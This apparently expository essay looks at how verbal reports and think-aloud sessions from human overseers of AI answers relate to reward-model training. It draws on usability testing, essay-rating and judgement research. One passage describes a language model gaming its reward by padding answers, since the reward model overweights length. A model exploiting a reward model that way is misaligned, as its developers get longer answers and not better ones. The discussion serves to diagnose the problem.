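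Nisbett and Wilson explained the agreement by training. Clinicians learn which test scores indicate severe illness, and brokers learn which figures indicate a sound company, so either could probably have written down roughly the right weights before judging any cases. If this is correct, an expert overseer should be fairly accurate about the criteria her profession teaches but much less accurate about what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which she saw two answers or the quality of the one she read just before. They also expected people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. For example, a doctor might mark an answer down because it lacked a warning, then attribute the low mark to something the answer did include.

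Later work suggests that people have more insight into their own choices than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do, and then reported how they had chosen. The team used computer models to identify the process behind each person's choices and measured how well the report matched it. Unlike a simple comparison of weights, this method allows for people who do not weigh everything up. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a study of whether language models can describe their own decisions, cites this work as evidence that people can sometimes explain theirs accurately.

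### An example with accuracy and length

Suppose a cardiologist has picked the better answer from each of 200 pairs of AI answers. A colleague has scored each answer for accuracy on a five-point scale and counted its length in hundreds of words. Because the cardiologist's verdicts are choices, the researcher fits the logistic formula used for reward models and gets a weight of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for length.

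In a new pair, answer A is one point less accurate than answer B and 200 words longer:

score difference = 1.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.4

P(A preferred to B) = σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60

The equation predicts that she will choose A about 60% of the time, although A is the less accurate answer. When someone asks how she decides, she mentions only accuracy. Accuracy does affect her choices, but if it were her only criterion, with the same weight of 1.2, she would choose A only 23% of the time. No one could detect the difference from a single verdict, because she would sometimes choose A either way. Detecting it takes many pairs, and even with 200, the estimate of the length weight could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

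With weights of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for length, 150 extra words make up for one lost point of accuracy. The larger weight doesn't mean that accuracy matters more to her, because the weights depend on the units. If the colleague had counted length in thousands of words instead of hundreds, its weight would have been 8. Whether the trade-off is a fault depends on what the extra words contain. Longer answers may include advice that patients need, and we can't tell from the equation whether a doctor values that advice or is impressed by length.

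### Reward models as policy capturing

A reward model also infers criteria from choices, but on a much larger scale. Coyne quotes a description of RLHF as suited to intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", which is also the reason for inferring an expert's criteria from choices. If a reward model could use only accuracy and length, training it on the cardiologist's choices would amount to the regression above. In practice it takes the whole text as input and learns which features predict the choices. It can therefore pick up features that no researcher thought to score, but it does not come with a list of named weights. Developers can recover some of them by scoring answers on features they care about and regressing the reward model's scores on those features, or by having a language model draft a rubric from the preferences.

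Suppose the reward model learns the cardiologist's weights exactly. During training, a language model can then raise its reward by 0.8 for every 100 words it adds, whether or not they improve the answer. Its reward rises even if the answer loses a point of accuracy, as long as it adds more than 150 words. A developer who had only read the cardiologist's explanations would expect training to improve accuracy, and might be puzzled when the answers got longer.

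Most reward models also learn from many people at once. If half the overseers cared only about accuracy and half only about length, the model would give some weight to both and describe no individual overseer. Coyne notes that developers can record either the majority's choice or the share of people who made it. If three overseers each had an independent 60% chance of preferring A, the majority would prefer it about 65% of the time. A model trained on majority verdicts would then learn a score difference of about 0.6, instead of the 0.4 it would learn from the shares, exaggerating how much the overseers liked A.

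### What the weights leave out

Regression cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. Suppose that in all 200 of the cardiologist's pairs, each extra point of accuracy came with exactly 100 extra words. Only the sum of the two weights would then affect the predictions, so any two weights adding up to 2.0 would fit her choices equally well. But those weights would give different predictions for the new pair, in which the less accurate answer is the longer one.

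| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Predicted chance that she chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 98% |

Features are rarely correlated this strongly, but weaker correlations also make their weights harder to estimate. A correlation of 0.9 between the differences in accuracy and length would roughly double the uncertainty about each weight. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would reduce that uncertainty only slowly. It would be better to include pairs that break the pattern, for example by padding an inaccurate answer or trimming an accurate one. Nisbett and Bellows did something similar when they varied the five facts about the job applicant independently. However, edited answers may look odd, and an overseer may judge them differently from the ones she usually sees.

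A regression cannot give a weight to a feature that nobody measured, and it may attribute that feature's effect to one that was measured. Suppose the cardiologist is indifferent to length but likes answers that sound confident, with a weight of 1.6 per point of confidence. If confidence rises by half a point with every 100 words, a regression that omits confidence will give length a weight of 0.8 per 100 words. The developer might then shorten the answers but keep the confident tone that actually influences her. A reward model's input includes both tone and length, but the model cannot separate their effects if the two always go together in its training data.

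A regression can fit a judge's verdicts well without showing how she reached them. A physician might reject any answer with the wrong dose and otherwise take the shorter one. A weighted sum could predict most of her choices, even though she never trades one feature against another. In *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued that regression and process tracing, which includes thinking aloud, describe the same judgements at different levels of detail, and that researchers can use them together. A transcript might reveal the physician's rule about doses, and her other verdicts would show how consistently she follows it. If a researcher hears the cardiologist mutter "sounds sure of itself" over several answers, the researcher can score all 400 for confidence, rerun the regression, and see whether length keeps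 its weight.

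## The case that imperfect reports are still useful for finding problems

The cardiologist's remark "sounds sure of itself" is a useful clue even if she doesn't fully understand her own thinking. Usability practitioners treat spoken reports in much the same way. They value a report for the product faults it helps them find, so they tolerate a good deal of error in it.

A lead is worth following when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the benefit of fixing the fault, exceeds the effort of checking. If a designer needs an hour to check a user's complaint about a menu, and fixing a real fault would save a net 20 hours of help-desk calls, the complaint is worth checking as long as the chance that it is right is better than one in 20. Reports that were wrong 19 times out of 20 would be of little use to a psychologist trying to explain how people think.

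### How the method changed in usability testing

Clayton Lewis introduced the method to software designers in an IBM report, *Using the "thinking-aloud" method in cognitive interface design* (1982). *Learning to use a text processing system* (Lewis and Mack, 1982) reported what people said while learning a word processor. A designer can see from a recording that a beginner pressed the wrong key. If the beginner also says she expected "Return" to take her back a page, the designer has some idea what to change.

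Writers on usability testing usually cited Ericsson and Simon's theory as their authority, but Boren and Ramey (2000), in *Thinking aloud*, found that neither the published advice nor what practitioners did followed it. Session moderators asked participants to clarify their remarks and reflect on what they had done. Boren and Ramey thought the moderators did this on purpose, because they found the answers more useful than the fragments people produce when left alone. They proposed a compromise in which the moderator murmurs "um-humm", as a listener normally would, and asks only brief questions that introduce no new ideas.

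Questioning users during tasks is now normal. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* cites a 2012 survey of 207 practitioners by McDonald and colleagues, in which about 70% said they did so at least some of the time. Hertzum and Kristoffersen later observed 12 sessions and counted one word from the moderator for every five to seven from the user.

This looser practice is usually called relaxed thinking aloud, in which people voice their thoughts along with reasons, explanations and opinions. It covers all three of Ericsson and Simon's levels, while classic thinking aloud stops at Level 2. A moderator can prompt relaxed speech by asking why someone pressed a key, but people also produce it unprompted. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) cites Willis and McDonald's suggestion that users do so because they know the product is being tested and think their reflections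 are wanted. In four studies that described their method as classic, explanations and descriptions of problems still made up 14% to 50% of what users said.

Usability testers also want to hear about feelings, because a designer needs to know when a page makes someone angry. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) points out that Ericsson and Simon explicitly left feelings out of the thoughts they considered. That makes sense for a theory of problem solving.

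### The dispute over moderators who ask questions

For *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, Liam O'Brien and Stephanie Wilson interviewed nine practitioners in the UK who question users during tests. Most said one of their most useful questions was what the user expected to happen next. They ask it before the user clicks, because afterwards people tend to describe what they saw as what they had expected. They also use questions to slow down people who move too fast to follow. To get a user to notice a button labelled "Print" without saying the word, one moderator asked how the user would keep a copy of the page.

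These practitioners knew that their questions changed what users did. Several said that usability tests are artificial anyway, since people in a test persist with tasks they would abandon at home. They would rather understand a problem well enough to fix it than preserve behaviour that was never quite natural. They also said they could allow for a hint when they interpreted the result. If someone still can't find a feature after a hint, the feature is probably very hard to find.

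Rolf Molich, who runs a Danish usability consultancy, disagreed sharply in *Letter to the Editors of JUX* (2024). He objected that nine interviews could not support general conclusions and did not address whether questioning was a good way to run a test. He advises moderators to "shut up and observe". A sceptical manager can ask why a participant's opinion is better than his own, but he can't raise that objection to a recording of people failing to complete a purchase. Molich does not object to asking users what they think, only to calling it a usability test.

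He also observes that usability tests are robust enough to reveal real problems even when the moderator makes mistakes. This weakens the practitioners' appeal to experience, because a moderator who keeps getting useful results may never find out that her questions are doing harm.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether questioning users reveals more problems. In *Look Who's Talking*, a comparison of silent and questioning moderators, questions that sought explanations and opinions drew the most remarks about users' difficulties. Requests to clarify an action mostly drew plain descriptions of it. The questions lengthened the sessions but did not change how many tasks people completed. According to O'Brien and Wilson, questioning revealed more problems in this experiment, although most of the extra ones were minor. They report that a similar experiment by Alhadreti and Mayhew found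 about the same number with or without questioning.

Even the practitioners who liked asking questions worried about turning users into critics. One complained that if a participant says a button should be pink, colleagues will take it very seriously and design one. They preferred to treat a suggestion as a clue to an underlying difficulty, which is also a sensible way to treat an overseer's advice about how an AI answer should look.

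### Talking during the task or afterwards

A moderator can avoid disturbing the task by saving questions for a retrospective report. Hertzum's meta-analysis shows what testers gain and lose by this, drawing on 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective reports from 29 studies of usability tests. The products were mostly websites, with some games, office programs and healthcare systems. In the usual retrospective session, users worked silently and then commented on a video of what they had done.

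| Outcome | Comparisons | Retrospective minus concurrent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (log ratio) | 16 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Time on the tasks | 9 | −0.43 | −0.64 to −0.21 |
| Total session time | 6 | 2.09 | −0.48 to 4.67 |
| Problems found per session | 14 | −0.07 | −0.52 to 0.37 |
| Share of remarks explaining something or stating a problem | 4 | 1.27 | −1.31 to 3.85 |
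| Share of remarks proposing a design change | 4 | 2.78 | −5.18 to 10.75 |

These differences are in standard deviations, except the one for task success, which is the logarithm of a ratio. Users who talked during the tasks took 0.43 standard deviations longer on them, the only difference in the table whose interval excludes zero. The figure for task success corresponds to a success rate of 52% in the retrospective groups when the rate in the concurrent groups is 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

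Hertzum concludes that the choice between concurrent and retrospective reports has no effect on the number of problems found. That is fair as a description of the average, but results vary between studies. Alshammari and colleagues found 16.8 problems per user with concurrent reports and 9.0 with retrospective ones, while van den Haak and colleagues found 13.1 and 16.0 in one of their studies. Both differences were statistically significant, in opposite directions. The average is therefore weak evidence that the two methods would do equally well on a particular product. Concurrent reports uncovered between 47% and 85% of the problems found by all the methods in a study combined, and retrospective reports between 25% and 85%.

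The evidence that people explain more and propose more changes afterwards is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. Hertzum calls the conclusion probable, because the effects are large but the intervals include zero. For design proposals, one study of 12 people found an effect of 10.5 standard deviations, while the simple average of the other three studies is about 0.4. In one of those three, Ji and Rau tested a chatbot and had users comment on the chat history afterwards. Design proposals made up 22% of users' remarks while they were chatting and 15% afterwards.

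If people explain more afterwards, the explanations don't seem to help testers find more problems. This may not count against relaxed thinking aloud, because the practitioners in *Talking About Thinking Aloud* mainly wanted explanations to help them fix problems they had already seen, and a count of problems can't measure that benefit. Hertzum notes that none of the 29 studies checked whether designers went on to fix anything.

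Retrospective sessions can also be expensive. When Peute and colleagues tested a healthcare system, the average session lasted 50 minutes with concurrent reports and 87 with retrospective ones. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered some lawyers for AI training work, the extra 37 minutes would cost nearly $250 a session. Testers may recover some of this cost during analysis. In Charoenpruksachat and Longani's study of a mobile game, analysts needed 24% less time to go through sessions in which users had commented on a video.

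### What speech adds to watching

Five of the studies recorded how the testers found each problem. They found some problems only in what users did, some only in what users said, and some in both. The table gives a simple average of the five studies, which were all the same size.

| How testers found the problem | Concurrent: problems per user | Retrospective: problems per user |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 4.3 (40%) | 3.7 (34%) |
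| Speech only | 1.8 (16%) | 3.0 (27%) |
| Both | 4.7 (44%) | 4.3 (39%) |

In every study, users' speech revealed problems that testers had missed by watching. With concurrent reports, the share of problems found only through speech ranged from 4% in one study to 28% in another. When testers both saw and heard a problem, the user's words often helped to explain it. The difference between the two columns may be due to chance, since the pooled effects were not significant.

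These studies don't compare people who thought aloud with people who never spoke. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, has made that comparison with its own data. In *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, Sauro and Jim Lewis (not Clayton Lewis) report that analysts who reviewed 153 videos found 36% to 50% more problems in those where users thought aloud. In a smaller set of 27 videos, users were silent about two thirds of the time. Half of what they said described their actions, and 27% explained their decisions.

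In a follow-up study, *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, Sauro, Atkins and Lewis had four analysts watch videos of people looking for a nonstop flight from Denver to Los Angeles on an airline's website. The analysts found 38 different problems in 16 videos with speech and 29 in 24 silent videos. Of these problems, 21 appeared in both sets, 17 only in the videos with speech, and 8 only in the silent ones. The firm reports the difference as just significant, but its calculation counts the shared problems twice. A sign test on 17 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.11. The analysts also knew which videos had sound and may have expected to find more problems in those. Still, the result agrees with the larger comparison, and the analysts found more problems in the videos with speech even though there were fewer of them.

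### Analysts who watch the same session and list different problems

In one of the airline videos, a user choosing seats says, "Which one am I selecting for? Oh, I just selected for Los Angeles." Only two of the four analysts recorded this as a problem. Researchers call such disagreement between the people analysing a session the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four people separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. All four people found 20% of these, while 46% were each found by only one person.

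The usual measure of the effect compares two analysts at a time and then averages over all the pairs:

any-two agreement = problems both analysts found / problems at least one of them found

In the silent airline videos, one analyst found 10 problems and another found 16, with 8 in common. Their agreement was 8 / (10 + 16 − 8), or 44%. Sauro collected 33 averages of this measure in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median of 27%. The median was 59% for the nine in which the analysts had watched the same users. These figures all depend on a judgment about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem, and only one of the studies included an explanation of how matches were decided.

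In the airline study, average agreement was 41% with speech and 34% without. Speech might reduce the disagreement because users partly explain themselves, but this difference is too small to show much.

How much the evaluator effect matters depends on the purpose of the study. Sauro points out that analysts with different perspectives find more problems together than any of them would alone, which helps a team that wants a long list of things to fix. But disagreement between analysts is a problem for anyone who wants to report how often something happens. If two analysts can't agree on whether a user was confused, a finding that 30% of users were confused depends heavily on who watched the videos.

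### When the mistake is invisible

A usability tester sets the task and knows what counts as success. If a user who needs a nonstop flight books one that stops in Phoenix, the tester can see the mistake even if the user doesn't. A researcher has much less to observe when an overseer compares two AI answers. The recording shows her scroll, pause and click on B, but a wrong click looks the same as a right one. Most of the evidence about her reasoning would have to come from speech alone, but only 16% of the problems that usability testers found with concurrent reports were identified that way.

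In the apixaban case, a researcher who didn't know the correct weight limit would find nothing odd in the recording. People talk about difficulties they notice and hesitate over some they can't name, but someone who believes a false statement may neither comment nor hesitate. To detect that mistake, the researcher has to know the right answer in advance, for example by seeding the output with an error that the overseer ought to catch.

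The usability approach works better for faults that the overseer does notice. If a cardiologist says, "That's the old guideline," a developer can look up the current one. It doesn't matter much if the cardiologist is sometimes wrong, because checking is quick and an outdated guideline could harm patients. The approach also suits the grading task itself, which is usually software with a page of instructions. An overseer who asks whether "complete" includes side effects has found an ambiguity in the instructions, whichever answer she chooses.

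A moderator's questions do more damage when an overseer is judging AI outputs than they do in a usability test. They can change the overseer's verdict, which a developer may want to use to train a model, whereas nobody needs the result of a usability task, such as which flight the user booked. A developer could question overseers in separate sessions and keep the verdicts from those sessions out of the training data.

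The moderator could also wait for the verdict and then ask about it during a replay. This keeps the questions from influencing that verdict, but the reasons may be unreliable, as they were for the people in Johansson and colleagues' experiment who defended a choice they hadn't made. The questions may also still affect the next verdict. Hertzum describes a study by Willis and McDonald in which users who reported after each task explained more than those who waited until the end of the session, but worked more slowly and made more errors. An overseer with many pairs to judge faces the same choice, and may forget the early pairs by the end.

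Recording may also change who takes part. In four online studies by MeasuringU, 50% of participants dropped out when asked to think aloud, compared with 19% of those asked only to share their screens. Many annotators work remotely, and those who agree to be recorded may judge differently from those who refuse.

The evaluator effect could well be larger for AI evaluation, because the analyst has to understand the subject. Hertzum notes that usability tests in complex fields depend on having experts in those fields on the team. An analyst with no medical training might hear the physician say "that's two out of three" and not realise that she was applying the rule for halving the dose. Two physicians would both understand the remark, but they might disagree about whether she should have mentioned the weight limit. A single analyst could still give a developer a useful list of things to check.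 To report how often overseers make a particular mistake, the developer would need at least two analysts who know the subject, and would have to publish how often the analysts agreed.

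## Does talking change the verdict?

A developer who wants to train a model on verdicts from think-aloud sessions needs to know whether the overseer would have reached the same verdicts silently. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested this with people judging AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from studies of essay rating, and most of the rest comes from laboratory tasks.

Whether talking changes the verdict also depends on what the overseer is asked to say. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that classic thinking aloud will at most slow her down, but that having to give reasons (Level 3) may change her verdict.

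### Four tasks with right answers

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory on 24 students. Each student worked on four kinds of problem: one in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two in silence with a report straight after each problem. There were 45 scored problems of each kind, and students earned 5 cents for every correct answer. For the think-aloud problems, the researchers asked for thoughts without explanations and had to prompt a quiet student only about once in 50 problems.

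Two of the tasks met Ericsson and Simon's conditions. In one, students rearranged five letters, such as GORRI, into a word (rigor). In the other, they had to pick the gamble with the higher average payoff, such as a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32 on average) over a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21). Talking was more likely to affect the other two tasks. Adding three three-digit numbers mentally puts a heavy load on short-term memory. In Raven's matrices, people complete a pattern of shapes, so they have to turn pictures into words to think aloud.

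| Task | Expected effect of talking | Accuracy, aloud minus silent | Average time on correct answers, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | Possible disruption | −14 points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | Slower at most | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | Slower at most | +20 points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible disruption | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

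Students took longer on all four tasks when they talked, but the difference was significant only for anagrams and gambles. The theory correctly predicted that talking would affect addition, but it did not predict the effect on gambles, and talking turned out to have no significant effect on the matrices. Russo and colleagues concluded that theory could not yet predict which tasks talking would alter, and that researchers should check with a silent control.

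The sizes of these effects are less certain. Each accuracy comparison is between six students who talked and six who did not. The analysis allowed for some students being better than others overall, but one or two students who were unusually good at multiplication could still account for much of the gain on gambles.

Russo and colleagues suggest four ways talking could have affected accuracy, though they stress that all four are speculation. Speaking takes up attention that the task may need, which would explain the drop in accuracy on the addition problems. Hearing a number said aloud can help someone remember it. Talking also gives people a chance to notice how they are working and find a better method. People who know that a researcher will study the recording may try harder to avoid mistakes. The researchers thought this extra care might have helped with the gambles, because multiplying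 decimals mentally is tedious and students could easily take a shortcut.

Of the four tasks, choosing between gambles is the most like an overseer's work, since both involve comparing two options on more than one feature. Overseers take shortcuts too: the annotators in De Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study often skipped the later parts of answers. If being recorded makes an overseer read to the end, her spoken verdicts may be better than her usual ones, and a developer who studied only the recordings would then overestimate the quality of the training data. But silent work in a laboratory is not always the right standard for comparison. Russo and colleagues point out that people in some real jobs may be as motivated as people who know they are being recorded, and this could be true of an overseer whose client checks her work.

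In the retrospective conditions, where students reported only after each problem, accuracy mostly moved in the same direction as when students talked during the task. Students in these conditions knew they would have to report, so they may have tried harder or memorised a few steps to have something to say. An overseer who expects a replay after every verdict could do the same.

Talking can also change how people reach a choice without changing the choice itself. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people chose between brands, some while thinking aloud and some in silence. Talking didn't affect which brand they picked, but those who talked seem to have compared the brands one attribute at a time, while the silent group tended to consider one brand at a time. If the same happened when overseers judged AI answers, a developer could safely use the verdicts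 but would get a misleading picture of how overseers normally read.

### The average over many studies

The best evidence for Ericsson and Simon's view is a meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). It covers 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. For classic thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed significantly better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to make people slower.

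A correlation of −0.03 is tiny. On a task that half of people pass, it would mean that about 48.5% of those who talk pass, compared with 51.5% of those who don't. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the comparison with silent groups could have gone against him, so the result is hard to dismiss on that ground.

Thinking aloud can affect performance on a particular task even when it makes no significant difference on average. Russo and colleagues also found no significant difference when they averaged over their four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. Fox and colleagues checked whether it mattered if a task was mainly visual and found that it did not, but tasks differ in many other ways.

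Fox had already found an exception in an experiment with Neil Charness, which Double and Birney (2019) describe in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices. Younger adults did not improve, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence of this.

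*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment large enough to look for small effects. In it, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and another 60 played without being asked to talk. On the problems that both groups attempted, the talkers solved 49% and the silent group 53%. This gap could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.067), but it is also roughly what we would expect from a correlation of −0.03. The talkers took 125.1 seconds on average and the silent group 117.7, a statistically significant difference.

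The same problems were hard for the talkers and the silent group. When Wurgaft and colleagues split the talkers randomly into two halves, the halves' success rates correlated at 0.83 across problems. The correlation between the talkers and the silent group was 0.79, which was not significantly lower. If talking had changed how people solved the problems, some problems would probably have become easier and others harder.

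Two details complicate this comparison. A computer monitored speech and told people to talk more if they had been too quiet over a 20-second period, which is more intrusive than an occasional murmur from a researcher. The team also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 spoken trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, but had no equivalent way to remove inattentive people from the silent group. If people who gave up also went quiet, discarding their trials would have raised the talkers' success rate and hidden part of the harm from talking.

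Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 99 participants trick questions, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if you pass the runner in second place, you are now second, though many people say first. The researchers detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or tempting wrong ones. But with groups this small, they would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about 30% of the time. After each question, the silent group also had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which could have made them more suspicious of later questions and so reduced any difference between the groups.

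Other studies have found that classic thinking aloud makes people perform worse. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) had 60 psychology students interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables. Students who studied a graph in silence and then explained it gave more correct interpretations than those who thought aloud throughout. To test two other explanations, the researchers had some students think aloud alone and others think aloud and then give a summary, as the silent group did. Both groups did about as badly as the first think-aloud group, so neither the researcher's presence nor the chance to summarise seems to explain the difference.

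Ali and Peebles call their results definitive, which is too strong for four groups of 15 students. Still, one might have expected talking to be harmless, because the graphs stayed in view and the students did not have to remember the numbers. Hertzum also cites studies in which classic thinking aloud worsened performance on spatial tasks and changed how people braked and accelerated while driving.

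These results suggest that classic thinking aloud will probably lower an overseer's accuracy by a few points at most when she is reading text. I would be more cautious about charts, images, and long answers she has to remember while reading the next one. The extra time is more predictable. MeasuringU found that usability tasks took about 20% longer when people talked, and Hertzum's meta-analysis also found that talking slowed people down. If an overseer has a fixed time for each comparison, she may have to read less.

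### When people have to give reasons

In all these experiments except the choice between brands, the researchers knew the right answer. Overseers often judge tone, clarity or helpfulness, where there may be no right answer. When there isn't one, an overseer who thinks aloud and one who works silently can disagree without either being wrong.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler used expert opinion in place of an answer key. Students tasted five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others simply rated the jams. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams and 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons first.

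In a second study, students chose psychology courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others considered how each piece of information about every course affected their preference. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons may settle on features that are easy to put into words and choose based on those. They proposed that people who evaluate every attribute tend to find something good and bad about each option, so their ratings move closer together.

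The second effect could be a problem for rubrics. An overseer who must score ten criteria before giving an overall mark is in a similar position to the students who considered every fact about every course. If her marks for a good answer and a mediocre one move closer together as a result, a reward model trained on those marks will learn a smaller difference than she would otherwise have expressed.

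These results seem to contradict Fox and colleagues' finding that explaining improves performance, but the difference may come from the tasks. A student who explains each step of a puzzle may catch a mistake because each step is either valid or not, whereas a reason for liking a jam can't be checked that way. If this is correct, having to explain would help an overseer work out the apixaban dose, but it could make her worse at judging which of two condolence letters is kinder. This is a guess based on separate lines of research, as no single study here compared the two kinds of task.

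Expertise probably also matters. In *The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (1989), Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that explaining an attitude was less likely to change it when people knew a lot about the subject. The jam tasters were students, while overseers are often specialists. A cardiologist has probably considered many times why one treatment plan is better than another, so explaining it again may not change her judgment. She may have thought much less about why one chatbot's tone is better than another's.

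Even a form that asks only for a number can influence people. In experiments that Double and Birney describe, students who rated their confidence after each of Raven's matrices solved more of them than students who did not. When they repeated the experiment with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and harmed those who were not. The effect weakened when they asked how "likely" an answer was to be right instead of how "confident" the person felt. Other researchers found that confidence ratings had no effect on answers to general knowledge questions. Overseers often have to rate how sure they are or how strongly they prefer an answer, so a silent control should include those ratings if they are part of the normal job.

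Another possible harm is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes a person worse at recognising it later. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and their capitals. The researchers suggested that describing a face draws attention to features that are easy to name and away from those that aren't.

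Later studies cast doubt on the size of the effect, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with a plan published in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014) shows that people who wrote their description straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify the robber. Those who wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, were 16 points less likely. The effect is real, but it is smaller than in the original study and depends heavily on timing.

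Ericsson (2002) distinguishes experiments on witnesses' descriptions from procedures that let people express their thoughts freely. The distinction seems fair, since the witnesses had to describe a face from memory, while an overseer usually has the AI's answer in front of her. The effect found in those experiments would be more relevant if she had to describe an AI-generated portrait or voice and later say which of two versions was closer to the original.

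The experiments with jams, courses and faces are therefore evidence about the effects of comment boxes and "why" questions. They don't show that an overseer who mutters "two point five, there it is" will reach a different verdict. But usability testers have found that it can be hard to get people to think aloud without explaining themselves.

### Essay raters

The closest comparison with AI evaluation is Khaled Barkaoui's *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating* (2011). Barkaoui recruited about 60 people to mark essays by learners of English. Like many people who oversee AI, they read a text and scored it on a written scale, and there was no independently correct score. About half were trainee English teachers who had never marked such essays, and the rest were typically teachers with at least ten years' experience.

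The 25 raters in the think-aloud group marked 12 essays in silence, received training in thinking aloud, and then marked 12 different essays while talking. Another 34 raters marked all 24 in silence. About two weeks later, everyone marked the same essays again using a different scale. One scale required a single overall score, and the other required separate scores for five qualities, including organisation and linguistic accuracy. The raters worked at home, and those who thought aloud had instructions to talk as if to themselves.

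Barkaoui used a statistical model to estimate how severe each rater was, after allowing for the quality of the essays. Raters' severity in silence and while talking had a correlation of 0.83, so harsh raters mostly remained harsh. But in 10 of 50 cases (25 raters on each of two scales), a rater's severity differed significantly between the two conditions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such cases.

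This suggests that talking changed how severely some people marked, even if it had little effect on the group overall. The raters' scoring also became less predictable. On a measure where 1 means scores vary about as much as the model predicts and higher values mean more erratic scoring, their average rose from 0.92 in silence to 1.06 while talking. The change is small, since individual raters' values typically differed from the average by about 0.4.

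The differences could also be due to practice or tiredness, because everyone in the think-aloud group marked in silence first. The essays also changed between the two conditions. Because the silent group marked both batches, the model can allow for one batch being better overall, but not for a rater's particular dislike of an essay in the second batch. None of the raters had used either scale before, so they may still have been working out how to apply them. We would expect some drift in severity even without talking. This could be checked by correlating the 34 silent raters' severity on the first 12 essays with their severity on the other 12. If that correlation were also about 0.83, talking would have added little to the drift.

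Barkaoui interviewed the raters about their experience as well. Their answers, from the 25 who thought aloud, include several of the causes that Russo and colleagues had proposed:

| What raters reported | Number of raters |
|---|---|
| Thinking aloud was difficult, tiring or demanding | 16 |
| Rating took longer | 14 |
| They paid more attention to how they were rating | 9 |
| They felt less confident in their ratings | 7 |
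| Their criteria changed in some way | 6 |
| They gave more explanations and justifications | 5 |
| They considered the essays or ratings more carefully | 4 |
| The scores they gave were unaffected | 19 |

Some raters said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves, while others found it helped them judge the essays. Awareness of an audience seems to have affected seven raters, even though they were alone at home and had been told to ignore any audience. Those who gave extra justifications had drifted towards Level 3 without being asked.

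The last row of the table is hard to rely on because a rater who marks one set of essays in silence and another aloud cannot know what scores she would have given the second set in silence. Nisbett and Wilson's volunteers faced the same difficulty when asked how much the spilled coffee had mattered. Barkaoui's severity estimates, though confounded, are better evidence on this point than the interviews.

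Barkaoui observed that reading an essay aloud seemed to make raters better at spotting small errors but worse at following the essay as a whole. Similarly, overseers who read AI answers aloud might penalise awkward sentences more than usual and miss a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking overseers to read silently and speak only their own thoughts, although some will read aloud out of habit.

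Choi and Arguello (2026) found a similar mixture of experiences in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*. They asked 44 university employees how thinking aloud had affected them during half an hour of research on the link between gut bacteria and health. The answers described 21 different effects. Some participants said that talking broke their concentration, and one said it made them go off on tangents, while others said it helped them concentrate or kept them on track. One took the research more seriously "so I didn't sound stupid". There was no silent control, so the study can't show whether any of these effects were real. But if talking helps some people and hinders others, the average effect could be close to zero while many individual verdicts change.

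### What would settle the question for AI evaluators

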